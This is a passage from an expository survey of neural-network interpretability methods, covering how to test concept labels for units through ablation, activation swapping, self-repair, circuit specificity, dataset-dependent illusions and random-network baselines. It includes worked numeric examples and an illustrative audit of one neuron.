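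Even the best average correlation is low, since a correlation of 0.2 means that the label accounts for about 4% of the variation in a unit's activations. A few units in the transformer had labels with correlations above 0.5, including one that seems to be active only on ibexes and mountain goats. The study found no such units in the ResNet-50. One of the ResNet-50's units responded to both trains and invertebrates, so no single-concept label could describe it well.

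## Testing a label by changing the unit

The scores in the previous section test only the input claim. To test the output claim, a researcher has to change the unit's activation and see whether the network's output changes as the label implies.

### Choosing the new activation

| Change | What a matching change in the output shows | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Set the unit to zero | The output depends on the unit | Zero may be an abnormal value |
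| Set it to its average | The output depends on how the unit varies | The unit may never take its average value |
| Use its value on a random other input | The same, with a value that is normal for the unit | The value may conflict with the other units |
| Force it to a high value | The unit can produce the effect | It may not do so in normal use |
| Swap in its value on a chosen input | The unit carries what differs between the two inputs | The researcher must know what the new output should be |

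Removing random units also changes a network's output, so researchers need to check that removing the labeled units has a larger effect. They also need to check that unrelated outputs stay the same, as the buildings did when researchers removed an image generator's "tree" units.

Setting a unit to a value it never normally takes can change the network's output even when the unit's normal variation doesn't. Suppose a unit's activation a is always between 4 and 6, and a later neuron computes max(0, 3 − a). The later neuron's activation is normally 0. Setting the unit to zero raises it to 3, which may change the output, while setting the unit to its average of 5 leaves it at 0. But the average can also be an abnormal value. A unit that is at 0 on half of all inputs and at 10 on the rest never takes its average value of 5.

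The effect of setting a unit to zero differs between networks. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) reports that zeros were the more damaging choice for attention heads and MLP blocks. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues found the opposite for filters in image classifiers in *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018).

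*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) calls the effect of the replacement value itself "spoofing". To reduce it, the paper proposes setting the unit to the constant that gives the network the lowest loss. Suppose the loss is normally 2.0, and rises to 3.0 with the unit at zero, to 2.4 at its average and to 2.1 at the best constant. All three constants remove the same information, so 0.9 of the 1.0 increase from zeroing the unit is due to the choice of zero. The remaining 0.1 may still include some spoofing.

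Forcing a unit on is a useful test when several units can produce the same effect. Removing one of them may change nothing, but increasing its activation should still strengthen the effect, as *Many Are My Names* (2026) argues for SAE features. Because the forced values are artificial, that paper relies on the direction and consistency of the effects rather than their size.

Swapping gives the most specific prediction, because general damage to the network is unlikely to produce the exact output the label implies. The experiments on the maze agent's cheese channels used a version of this test.

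### Testing GPT-4's descriptions of neurons

In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues tested both claims for GPT-4's descriptions of neurons in GPT-2 XL. They picked 300 at random from the roughly 1,700 descriptions with a simulation score of at least 0.8, the top 0.6%.

For the input claim, the researchers took a description to mean that the neuron's activation is above zero on matching text and on no other text. They used GPT-3.5 to list 20 words or phrases that fit each description and to write a sentence containing each word or phrase. They also searched a large body of text for tokens that activate the neuron, and used GPT-3.5 to judge whether these tokens fit the description.

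On average, 64% of the matching phrases activated the neuron, and 50% of the activating tokens matched the description, giving an F1 score of 0.56. Random pairs of neurons and descriptions scored 0. These figures count any activation above zero, which is a strict rule, but fitting a cut-off for each neuron raised the F1 score only to 0.60. The F1 scores correlated at −0.1 with GPT-4's simulation scores. All the simulation scores were between 0.8 and 1, which leaves little room for a correlation, but within that range a higher simulation score did not indicate a more accurate description.

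Some of the errors suggest a better label. A neuron described as "days of the week" was active on days only when they followed the word "on", and it was also active on "Google" and "Facebook" after "on". Another, described as responding to small or minor changes, was about as active on words for big changes. In most cases, though, the extra activations had no clear relation to the description.

To test the output claim, Huang and colleagues swapped neuron activations between prompts. They illustrate this with a neuron labelled "years" and the prompt "The year after 2023 is". The researcher replaces 2023 with 2000, records the neuron's activation, and inserts that activation when the model runs on the original prompt. If the neuron carries the year, the model should answer 2001.

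The experiments covered six concepts, including numbers, verbs and locations, with two tasks for each, such as converting miles to kilometres. Every task had 256 pairs of prompts, and the score was the share of pairs in which the swap produced the expected answer. The researchers swapped groups of neurons and chose the groups in three ways:

- by how well GPT-4's descriptions linked the neurons to the concept
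- by how well the neurons' activations separated the concept's tokens from the others in the test prompts
- at random.

On most tasks, the groups of neurons chosen by their descriptions did about as well as random ones. On numbers, they beat the random groups but were still far behind those chosen by activation. In the first layer, the 20% of neurons chosen by activation accounted for 80% of the effect. So the layer contains neurons that carry these concepts, but the descriptions didn't help much in finding them. Huang and colleagues found no task in which swapping a single neuron changed the model's behaviour.

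However, a neuron can fail this test even when its label is accurate. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 5 on every year and 0 on everything else. The label "years" describes it perfectly, but replacing its activation on 2000 with its activation on 2023 just replaces 5 with 5, so the model's answer can't change. A swap between a year and some other word could reveal what this neuron does, but the experiments paired examples of the same concept.

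The error rates apply to one early set of descriptions. Later descriptions, such as those by Tigges and colleagues, fit better, but the output test by Gur-Arieh and colleagues showed that descriptions based only on inputs were still weak guides to a neuron's effect. *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups* (2025) therefore describes features in early layers by their inputs and later features by their effect on the output.

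Arora and colleagues found with their "say a capital" neuron that single neurons can matter more than the swaps suggested. But they had selected it for its influence on the same questions they tested, whereas Huang and colleagues started from the descriptions.

### Selective units in image classifiers

Morcos and colleagues asked whether units that respond to one class matter more to an image classifier than other units. They measured a unit's class selectivity as

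(μ₁ − μ₂)/(μ₁ + μ₂),

where μ₁ is its average activation on the class that activates it most and μ₂ its average on all other classes. Averages of 6 and 2 give a selectivity of 0.5. A unit that is active on only one class scores 1.

Morcos and colleagues then set each unit to zero and measured the increase in the network's loss. In a small network for handwritten digits, the rank correlation between a unit's class selectivity and this increase was only 0.095. In a convolutional network that sorts small pictures into ten classes, the correlation was −0.428, so more selective filters tended to matter less. This relationship came mostly from early layers and was absent in later ones. They warned that studying highly selective units may be misleading, but added that they had tested selectivity for classes, not for features such as wheels or snow.

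The classifier experiments by Bau and colleagues in 2020 seem to suggest the opposite. They studied the 512 filters in the last convolutional layer of a network that distinguishes 365 kinds of scene. Using the training pictures, they ranked the filters by how much removing each one reduced the network's ability to tell ski resorts from other scenes. The four most important filters matched snow, mountains, houses and trees. They measured the effects below on new pictures. Guessing would score 50% on the ski resort test and 0.27% on all classes.

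| Filters removed | Ski resort or not | All 365 classes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| 4 most important for ski resorts | 64.0% | not given |
| 20 most important for ski resorts | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| The other 492 | 77.7% | 2.1% |

The other classes gave similar results. Removing the 20 most important filters for a class lowered accuracy on that class to 53.0% on average.

Both findings can be true because they concern different kinds of damage. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2018) measured both kinds in the same network. Removing a filter for beds lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but lowered accuracy by 23 points on youth hostels and 15 on bedrooms. Overall accuracy is an average over all 365 classes, so a 23-point loss on one class lowers it by about 0.06 points. Across the network's units, removing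 more class-selective units tended to do less damage to overall accuracy but more to the worst-affected class.

The ski resort experiment provides limited evidence about labels, because Bau and colleagues chose the filters for their importance and looked at the labels afterwards. The most important filters had sensible labels, but another filter labelled "snow" might have no effect. Zhou and colleagues' examples come closer to testing whether a label predicts what happens when a filter is removed. When they removed a filter that responds to waterfalls, the classes that lost accuracy included waterfalls, fountains and hot springs.

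*Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) describes experiments that discouraged class selectivity in units during training, and reports that networks don't need to learn it. A network may still rely on selective units once it has them, so these experiments don't show that labels for existing units are wrong.

### The functional-role objection

Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, gives a philosophical reason for demanding this kind of evidence. Having a concept involves both recognising what it applies to and being able to do certain things with it. A child who has learned addition can solve new sums, and doesn't merely recognise a sum on the page. On this view, part of a network represents a concept only if it meets two conditions:

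- Coactivation: it becomes active on instances of the concept.
- Functional role: removing or changing it takes away or changes what the concept does in the prediction.

Network Dissection tests only the first condition, and Freiesleben considers the evidence weak even there. The best examples in the 2017 study had an IoU of about 0.3, and up to 37 units in one network matched "airplane". Freiesleben also found the 2018 ablations unconvincing as evidence for the second condition, because the damage to single classes averaged around 8%. Freiesleben therefore expects that removing all 37 airplane units would hardly affect airplane recognition, and concludes that networks probably don't represent human concepts in individual units.

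The distinction is sound, but the prediction about the airplane units is less certain, because removing 37 units together can do much more damage than single removals suggest. In the ski resort experiment, removing 20 filters was enough to bring accuracy close to chance. That result is evidence that a group of filters with several different labels has a functional role, but Freiesleben asks for individual units that match a concept and whose removal destroys that concept's role.

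### Why finding no effect is weak evidence

A unit can fail the second condition because another unit has the same role. Suppose an output equals max(a, b), where a and b are the activations of two units, and both are 1 when a dog is present. Removing either unit then leaves the output at 1, but removing both lowers it to 0. Testing only one unit at a time would wrongly suggest that neither matters. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) found such redundancy in image classifiers. It also found units that mattered for most classes, for a few, or for none.

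Removing several units together can lead to a different conclusion than removing them one at a time. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) mentions a study whose results matched those of Morcos and colleagues when it removed single units, but whose cumulative removals suggested that selectivity is beneficial.

Later layers can also change their behavior to compensate when part of the network is removed. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) found that when one attention layer was removed from a language model recalling facts, another layer's contribution increased. Late MLP layers normally reduce the leading answer's score, and they can reduce it less when that answer has less support. A small total effect therefore doesn't show that the removed layer contributed little in the intact network.

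*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) extended this to single attention heads and ordinary text. It found compensation in many later layers of several models, but the amount varied between heads and the process was noisy and incomplete. It also traced the cancellation in MLP layers to a small set of neurons.

Some of the compensation happens without a backup unit. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) cites earlier work that attributes part of it to LayerNorm, a step that rescales each token's vector. In a simplified version, LayerNorm divides the vector by its length. Suppose the vector is (6, 8), with length 10, and its first entry supports the right answer. Rescaling turns that entry into 0.6. If a head contributed 3 of the 6, removing it leaves (3, 8), with length 8.54, and the rescaled entry is 0.35. Had the length stayed at 10, the entry would have fallen to 0.30, so the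 change in length makes up for about a sixth of the drop.

The apparent compensation may also depend on the replacement value. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* treats replacement values as doses, shows that zero and the average are different doses and that some doses fall outside the normal range, and questions how much of the reported self-repair is real. A researcher who finds no effect should therefore try several replacement values, remove similar units together and force the unit on before rejecting the label.

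### Whether the effect is specific

A large effect isn't enough to support a label either, if removing the same units would damage any task. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, measured this for circuits in five language models on six tasks, including addition, logic and science questions. They estimated the influence of every unit for each of 1,000 examples per task. A task's circuit consisted of the units that ranked in the top 10% for at least half of its examples.

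They then computed reuse, the share of an example's top units that belong to the task's circuit. They also computed the specificity gap, which is how much accuracy on a task falls when its own circuit is removed, minus the average fall when the other tasks' circuits are removed. If removing the addition circuit lowers accuracy on addition by 60 points and removing the other circuits lowers it by 58 on average, the gap is 2 points.

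| Units | Median reuse | Average specificity gap |
|---|---|---|
| Attention heads and whole MLP blocks | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
| MLP neurons | 3.9% | 29.4 points |

The larger units recur from example to example, but removing them damages other tasks about as much as their own. In one Llama model, the circuits of all six tasks shared 17 units, 14 of them MLP blocks. Labelling one of these blocks "addition" because removing it ruins addition would be a mistake. The neurons are much more specific, but few recur, so even a correct label for one may explain only some examples of a task. In a test on one model, SAE features were as specific as neurons and only slightly more consistent.

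Both contrasts held when Li and Subramani used averages instead of zeros, and when they estimated influence with a second method. The exact circuits are less certain. For heads and MLP blocks, the units in a circuit depended more on the method than on the task. The two methods' circuits for the same task had an overlap (Jaccard similarity) of 0.23, while the first method's circuits for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56.

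The size of the neuron circuits may partly explain the low reuse. The top 10% is more than 20,000 neurons per example, whereas Arora and colleagues needed only a few hundred for a simple task. But reuse stayed much lower for neurons than for larger units at every circuit size tested, from 1% to 30%.

### Reproducing the output from the concepts

Kumar and Ahuja's *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* (2026) argued against removal tests altogether, because nobody knows which value deletes a concept without affecting others, and the altered activations may be unlike any the network normally processes. Their alternative leaves the network unchanged and checks whether the explanation is enough to calculate the network's output.

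They applied this to methods that explain an image classifier's last layer with a few concept directions. The explanation gives each concept a weight for each class. The predicted class score is the sum of each concept's value in the picture times its weight. If "red" has a value of 0.8 and a weight of 3, and "ladder" has a value of 0.5 and a weight of 4, the predicted score for "fire engine" is 2.4 + 2.0 = 4.4. If the network's score is 7, the prediction is 2.6 too low.

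Their second measure converts the scores into probabilities and takes half the sum of the absolute differences. It is 0 for identical predictions and 1 for completely different ones. If the network gives three classes probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the explanation gives 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, the error is (0.2 + 0.2)/2 = 0.2.

To check the measures, Kumar and Ahuja started with a perfect explanation, the last layer's own weights. They randomised the importance of each concept, and then the concepts as well. The measured errors rose as expected. An earlier measure gave a perfect score even with random importances, because it ignored them.

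With five concepts per class, none of seven explanation methods closely reproduced a ResNet-50's class probabilities. The best, an SAE, had an average error of 0.195, and the others ranged from 0.384 to 0.932. Several methods gave the same top class as the network for about 99% of the pictures, so comparing only the top class would have hidden most of the error.

Five concepts may be too few, although some methods barely improved with more. The test also covers only directions in the last layer, where class scores are weighted sums. It scores each explanation as a whole, so a high error could come from missing concepts or wrong weights even if every label is correct.

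## Recognising labels that mislead

A label can be wrong because the vocabulary lacks the right word, as with letterbox bars in an image generator's output, or because the metric gives high scores to labels that are too broad. Other faults are harder to notice because the label sounds plausible and scores well.

### Labels that hold on only one dataset

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, ran 624,712 sentences through the language model BERT. The sentences came from one collection of questions from the website Quora, two of Wikipedia text and one of novels. BERT's last layer gives 768 numbers for a marker at the start of each sentence, and the researchers treated each number as a neuron.

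On Quora, the sentences that most strongly activated neuron 221 were questions about the meaning of songs. In one set of Wikipedia text, they began with dates. In the novels, they described characters taking something out of a coat or a briefcase. Anyone who used only one of these collections would have found a clear and consistent label.

Annotators then looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences, without knowing how Bolukbasi and colleagues had chosen each set. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets that most activated a neuron, 82% of the sets that most activated a random direction, and 14% of the sets picked at random. Each neuron had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across the four collections. Patterns were probably no more common for neurons than for random directions because these neurons are entries of a token's vector, where the axes have no special role. Patterns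 might be more common for MLP neurons.

The illusion arises partly because BERT gives similar sentences similar vectors. The ten sentences farthest along any direction therefore tend to share a theme, and each collection has its own themes. The annotators also contributed, since one found an average of 0.56 patterns per direction and another found 1.6.

If a label names a typical topic of the probing dataset, it is worth repeating the search on a different kind of text. Bolukbasi and colleagues also checked whether a word became steadily more or less common across five levels of a neuron's activation. Within a single text collection, this held for 23–30% of the pairs of neurons and common words, but only 1.9% of pairs passed in all four collections. By chance, about 1.7% would pass in one collection and almost none in all four, so some neurons do track a word in all four collections. *Interpreting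 Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) uses a quicker check and looks at whether a neuron's top prompts come from more than one part of a mixed text collection.

Labels for image units usually mislead when an object always appears with something else. Zaigrajew and colleagues used an image model to remove only the labelled object from a picture. Removing a volcano or a steam train brought the activation of the unit with that label close to zero. In the pneumonia example, a similar edit could show whether a unit responds to lung opacity or to the hospital's marking.

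Even a new sample from the same collection can change how a label scores. van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, scored descriptions of SAE entries in two language models several times, changing one part of the procedure at a time. They measured reliability with the intraclass correlation,

ICC = B/(B + W),

where B is the variance between entries and W is the variance of the same entry's score across repetitions. With B = 0.03 and W = 0.01, the ICC is 0.75, which they count as good. For simulation scores, it was only 0.03 and 0.16 in the two models when they changed the text collection, and about zero when they drew new examples from the same one. A low ICC can also mean that the entries differ little in quality, but either way the scores are a poor basis for picking out the best-labelled entries.

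### Labels that fit only the strongest activations

This made-up histogram shows a unit that is active on 2,000 of 10,000 pictures. Each block stands for 100 pictures.

| Activation | Pictures | Number | Showing snow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 to 8 | █ | 100 | 95 |
| 4 to 6 | ██ | 200 | 80 |
| 2 to 4 | █████ | 500 | 50 |
| 0 to 2 | ████████████ | 1,200 | 60 |

A researcher who looked only at the top 1% of pictures would see snow in 95 of 100 and label the unit "snow". But only 190 (10%) of the other 1,900 pictures that activate the unit show snow. Weighting each picture by its activation is a fairer test of the label, because a strong activation usually has more effect on later layers. If we use the middle of each range as the activation, snow accounts for 1,275 of a total activation of 4,400, or 29%.

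Oikarinen and Weng described a ResNet-50 filter that responds to snowmobiles and skis and more weakly to dogs. Another filter they described responds to different kinds of birds in different ranges of activation. A label based on the pictures that activate it most strongly would be too narrow, but "bird" would cover most of its activation range.

How much the weaker activations matter depends on the network and the layer. When Oikarinen and Weng removed ResNet-50's filters one at a time, the 2% of pictures that activated a filter most strongly accounted for 2.7% of its effect in the first layer and 13.6% in the last group of layers. Tigges and colleagues found that strong activations matter much more in their language model. A researcher can test the importance of weak activations by setting only those to zero and measuring how much the output changes.

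*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* checks whether a label fits a feature's whole activation range by testing it on ten examples from each tenth of the activation distribution, along with 100 inactive examples. Labels written from the top examples missed many weaker activations, while those written from the whole range were too broad. It may be best to keep the more precise label and state the activation above which it holds.

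### Units that respond when something is missing

Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *What is Missing?*, say that a neuron encodes the absence of a concept if adding the concept to an input lowers the neuron's activation. This can happen when the neuron has a negative weight from a unit that detects the concept, plus some source of positive activation. Suppose a neuron computes

max(0, 2a − 3b),

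where a is 1 if the picture shows a setter's coat and b is 1 if it shows a spaniel's snout. The coat alone gives 2, and the coat with the snout gives 0. The snout alone also gives 0, as does a picture of a car, although the values before the cut-off at zero are −3 and 0.

All of this neuron's top pictures will show setters' coats, with no sign that spaniels matter. A picture optimised to activate the neuron will leave out the snout too. Attribution methods estimate how much each part of a picture contributes to an output, so they can't highlight a snout that isn't in the picture.

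Hesse and colleagues therefore search for the inputs that give the lowest value before the cut-off. They also compute attributions for one class on pictures of other classes. For example, the snout in a picture of a spaniel should have a negative attribution for "setter".

The method was tested on real networks by pasting a small patch into a corner of each of the 100 pictures that most activated each channel in the last layer. The table gives the average activation.

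| Patch added | VGG19 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.98 | 0.18 |
| Random | 2.68 | 0.16 |
| Most activating | 3.88 | 0.25 |
| Least activating | 0.94 | 0.03 |

Mu and Andreas's formulas can include NOT, but they don't solve this problem. NOT means only that the filter's mask rarely overlaps the concept, and patches showing the excluded concepts lowered the activation no more than random patches did.

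The least activating patches had a significant effect on all 512 channels in VGG19 and 2,036 of 2,048 in ResNet-50. Hesse and colleagues chose these patches for their low activations, and almost any unit with negative weights has some pattern that lowers its value, whether or not the pattern has a name. The counts therefore don't show that nearly every label needs an exception. Their examples are more informative. For instance, one channel is active on Border Collies, and parts of Leonbergers, another breed of dog, suppress it.

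The effect on predictions is smaller than it first appears. Pasting in eight of the least activating patches for a picture's most important channel changed 84% of correct predictions, compared with 8% for random patches, but many of the least activating patches probably showed features of another class. When Hesse and colleagues allowed the patches only to lower activations, the least activating patches changed 8.2% of correct predictions and random patches changed 3.5%.

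Missing concepts can also hide a bias. Hesse and colleagues trained classifiers on images of skin lesions in which a colourful patch appeared beside every benign lesion and no malignant one. A standard correction penalises the network for using the patch as evidence that a lesion is benign. Their extended correction also penalises it for using the patch as evidence against malignancy.

| Correction | Accuracy without patches | Accuracy with patches on malignant lesions only |
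|---|---|---|
| None | 51% | 2% |
| Standard | 77% | 41% |
| Extended | 81% | 59% |

A classifier trained without patches also reached 81% on pictures without them. The 59% in the harder test shows that the extended correction did not remove the bias completely.

When a unit stays inactive on inputs that clearly fit its label, another concept may be suppressing it. Researchers can look for that concept in the inputs that give the unit its lowest values, then test it by adding it to inputs that activate the unit. Language models have such units too. For example, "twitter" suppresses a unit for web addresses.

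### Labels that would also fit an untrained network

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia language models and on copies with random weights. Llama 3.1 70B described 100 entries from each SAE. In a test called fuzzing, Llama then used each description to judge whether the tokens marked in a text activate the entry.

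In the largest model, with 6.9 billion parameters, the trained and random versions had very similar scores. The scores differed more in small models. As a control, Heap and colleagues gave every token a new random vector each time it appeared, and the scores fell almost to chance.

The control suggests an explanation. A network with random weights still starts from the same vector whenever it reads the same token, so an entry can be active on one word, such as "small". A description of that entry is easy to write and may be entirely correct. To find out how common such entries are, Heap and colleagues computed the entropy

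H = −Σ p log p,

where p is the share of an entry's activation that falls on each token. With logarithms to base 2, an entry that is active on only one token has an entropy of 0, and one that is equally active on eight tokens has an entropy of 3. In trained models, entropy rose in later layers, while in the random ones it tended to stay low. Only the trained models had entries with both high entropy and high scores.

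A high score can therefore support the input claim without showing that training created the pattern or that the network uses it. Average scores are especially weak evidence of learned concepts unless the researcher also reports them for a random network. Heap and colleagues studied only Pythia models, and they don't claim that SAEs find nothing extra in trained networks.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the trained language model but restricted the SAE, forcing each entry's direction to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to a random starting direction. Descriptions of these entries scored 0.88 on average, compared with 0.90 for an ordinary SAE. But this restriction still leaves room for learning, because a direction of length 1 with a similarity of 0.8 can have a learned part of length 0.6. When they instead set the weights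 that determine what activates each entry to fixed random values, only about 30% of entries scored above 0.7.

A large search can also find matches by luck, and shuffling the concept labels tests for this. *ConceptTracer* (Knauer, Beinrucker and Rodner, 2026) compared neurons in TabPFN, a network for tables of data, with emergency patients' diagnoses. It repeatedly shuffled the diagnoses among the hospital visits and counted how often the shuffled data matched a neuron as well as the real data did. Fewer than 1% of neurons had a significant and selective match. A unit in a random network could still pass this test, because its activations also depend on the input.

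### Labels that reflect the explaining model

One entry in a randomised Pythia model was active on "Stark" in "Starkville", in a company's name and in "Tony Stark". Llama, the explaining model, described the entry as active on nouns for people or entities that have authority over something, but the excerpts had only that string of letters in common.

If the model that wrote a description also scores it, it may repeat its mistake. Oikarinen and Weng point out that a shared misunderstanding, or even a code that people can't read, could get a high score. Feldhus and Kopf add that a high simulation score may come from the simulator's ability to spot patterns.

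In some experiments, van der Ben and colleagues kept the scoring model the same and changed only the explaining model or reworded its descriptions. The table gives the ICC for Pythia-160M first and Apertus-8B second. In the detection test, the scorer decides whether a whole passage would activate the entry.

| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explaining model | 0.57, 0.44 | 0.75, 0.85 | 0.30, 0.13 |
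| Wording | 0.86, 0.93 | 0.82, 0.93 | 0.24, 0.27 |

Fuzzing scores were unreliable even when only the wording changed. This casts doubt on individual scores in Heap and colleagues' experiment, though their detection scores were also similar for trained and random models. Van der Ben and colleagues found that the descriptions stayed similar in meaning even when their scores changed a lot, so comparing descriptions won't reveal that the scores are unreliable.

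*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses two models from different families, each of which writes descriptions and tests the other's. They write the descriptions from one set of articles and test them on another. The test includes examples from every quarter of the non-zero activations. It also includes inactive examples on which a similar entry is active, which are harder to rule out than random text.

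Two further controls can measure how much the models contribute. The first, used in PRISM, compares a label's score with the scores of labels written for other units. The second gives the explaining model randomly chosen excerpts and counts how often it still finds a theme. Models trained on similar text may share misconceptions, so a person should also check some of the examples.

### An audit of one neuron

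In a hypothetical example, a language-model neuron outputs zero whenever its value would be negative. A model has labelled it "medical advice" based on its top 20 excerpts on health websites. The label has an AUC of 0.95 in a test that compares top excerpts with random ones.

1. **Other datasets.** In novels, the top excerpts are lines such as "don't go in there", and in manuals they are instructions to disconnect the power first. The researcher changes the label to "warnings", which has an AUC of 0.90 on new text from all three collections.
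2. **Weaker activations.** The researcher reads 50 excerpts from each quarter of the non-zero activations. From the strongest quarter to the weakest, 47, 40, 21 and 6 contain warnings, compared with 5 of 50 inactive excerpts. Setting the lower half of the activations to zero has only 4% of the effect of removing the neuron, so the researcher limits the label to the upper half.
3. **Missing concepts.** The excerpts with the lowest values before the cut-off are mostly jokes. Putting a joke before a warning lowers the average activation from 6.0 to 1.8, while a neutral sentence of the same length lowers it only to 5.8. The label becomes "serious warnings".
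4. **A random network.** Neurons in a copy with random weights have an average AUC of 0.71, close to the trained network's 0.73. But the random neurons that score above 0.90 are each active on only one or two tokens, whereas this neuron is active on dozens.
5. **The explaining model.** A model from another family scores the new label at 0.87 and labels from other neurons at 0.56. A person who marks 100 excerpts without seeing the activations gets a similar result.

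The researcher can now say that the upper half of the neuron's activations indicates serious warnings. To find out whether the neuron also helps the model write such warnings, the researcher still has to remove it and compare the effect with that of removing random neurons.

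## Comparing labels across architectures

After successfully labelling one network, an analyst may want to use the same method on another and compare the results. The table shows how researchers usually label five kinds of unit.

| Unit | What they record | Where the concepts come from | Usual score | Intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter in an image classifier | A grid of activations for each picture | Annotated regions, word lists, captions | IoU with the annotated regions | Set the filter to zero |
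| Neuron in a language model | One number for each token | Descriptions by another language model | Correlation with simulated activations | Remove the activation or swap it between prompts |
| Attention head | Attention weights and an output vector | Grammatical annotations, lists of word pairs | Share of correct words or pairs | Remove or reverse the head's output |
| Channel in an image generator | A grid of activations for each generated picture | A segmentation model applied to the output | IoU and average causal effect | Force the channel off or on |
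| Channel or neuron in an agent | A grid or one number for each state | Quantities in the game and logged later moves | IoU with a formula, or success at predicting moves | Change the activation and watch the next action |

The definition in *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees* (Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues, 2026) can cover most of these cases. It divides concept detection into two steps. A probe takes a number, vector or map from the network, and a second function turns it into a value between 0 and 1. This definition makes clear what each method computes, but it doesn't put the scores on a common scale.

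### Three scores that can't be ranked

The best filters in the first Network Dissection study had an IoU of about 0.3. The formula "left leg down AND right leg down" matched a neuron in the lunar lander agent with a similarity of 0.98. OpenAI singled out GPT-2 XL neuron descriptions whose simulated activations had a correlation of at least 0.8 with the real ones. These numbers don't show that the agent's neuron has the best label and the filters have the worst.

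The first two scores are both IoUs, but one counts pixels and the other counts whole states of the game. A made-up lamp filter shows how much this difference matters. The dataset has 1,000 pictures of 10,000 pixels each, and 100 of them show a lamp that covers 500 pixels. The filter is active in 100 pictures, 90 of which show a lamp. Its mask covers 300 pixels in each of these 100 pictures, and in the 90 with a lamp, 200 of those pixels lie on the lamp.

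| What we count | Filter active | Lamp present | Both | IoU | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pictures | 100 | 100 | 90 | 0.82 | 0.89 |
| Pixels | 30,000 | 50,000 | 18,000 | 0.29 | 0.46 |

The unit, the label and the pictures are the same in both rows. The filter detects pictures with lamps well but outlines the lamps poorly, partly because its activation map is coarse.

IoU also depends on how common the concept is. Chance overlap is negligible for masks as small as Network Dissection's, but if a neuron is active in 90% of an agent's states and an unrelated concept is present in 90% of them, their IoU would be about 0.82. Judging the 0.98 therefore requires knowing how often both legs touch the ground.

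The third difference is the size of the search. Network Dissection compares each filter with 1,197 concepts. The lander agent has only about 26 concepts, but joining five of them with AND, OR and AND NOT gives more than five million possible formulas (65,780 ways to choose the concepts, times 81 ways to join them). Only about one in 300 neurons in GPT-2 XL reached the correlation of 0.8, so that figure involves a different kind of selection. It also comes from a sample with many top excerpts, which makes it easier for a broad description to score well.

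Even if two studies use the same metric, dataset and vocabulary, a difference in scores is hard to interpret without a baseline for each network.

### Design features that make single units meaningful

According to *Toy Models of Superposition*, applying a nonlinear function to each unit separately makes concepts more likely to align with individual units, while superposition makes this less likely.

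The first pressure exists because a rotation changes what a nonlinear layer computes. Suppose two neurons have the values 1 and −1, and the layer sets negative values to zero, giving (1, 0). If we first rotate the pair by 45 degrees, the values become (1.41, 0), and there is no negative value to remove. Rotating back then gives (1, −1) instead of (1, 0). *The Spotlight Resonance Method* (2025) presents evidence that applying a function to each neuron separately makes the neurons' axes special, so that activations may cluster along them.

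Residual connections, which carry each token's vector from layer to layer in a transformer, don't have this effect. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) proves that in an idealised network of this kind, one can mix all the entries of the vector, adjust the weights that read from and write to it, and get an equivalent network. A label for a single entry would then depend on an arbitrary choice of axes.

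Real transformers are slightly less symmetrical, partly because common training algorithms adjust each coordinate separately. *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (de Varda, D'Elia et al., 2026) tested this on 12 language models from six families, including Mamba, which isn't a transformer. The study matched each entry in one model's vectors to the most correlated entry in another model's, then measured the correlation on new sentences. The correlation averaged 0.27 with the original axes and 0.25 after a random rotation. The original axes did better in all 12 comparisons, and also when matched to brain scans of people reading the same sentences, but the best rotation found did better still. An entry of a token's vector is therefore a little more meaningful than a random direction, but the difference is too small to make it a good unit to label.

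*On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* (2023) suggests that residual connections might tie a network's axes to those of its input vectors. That could make models with the same input vectors share axes, but it wouldn't easily explain a match between model families that learned their input vectors separately.

The gated neurons in many current language models also compute their activations one at a time, so their axes are special. But the sign of each neuron's activation is arbitrary, because reversing the signs of both its ungated input weights w₂ and its output weights v leaves the model's output unchanged. Two neurons with the same role in different models can therefore have a correlation close to −1, which a search for positive correlations would miss.

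The experiments on AlexNet and the lander agent suggested that the effect of width depends on whether researchers measure the number of good units or their share of the layer. A wider layer can have more good units even when they make up a smaller share of the layer.

### Architectures and training tasks

The same ambiguity affects Network Dissection's comparison of architectures. Zhou and colleagues counted how many distinct concepts had a detector in the last convolutional layer of networks trained on scenes or objects. ResNet had the most, followed by DenseNet, VGG, GoogLeNet and AlexNet. When they divided the count by the number of units in the layer, VGG came first.

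Bau and colleagues describe IoU as "comparable across networks", and this study comes close to the ideal conditions for such a comparison because it used the same pictures, concepts and threshold throughout. Zhou and colleagues plausibly suggest that deeper architectures are more interpretable, but the networks also differ in width and in how their layers connect, so the ranking can't isolate the effect of depth. Some architectures may also have more units that respond to things outside the vocabulary.

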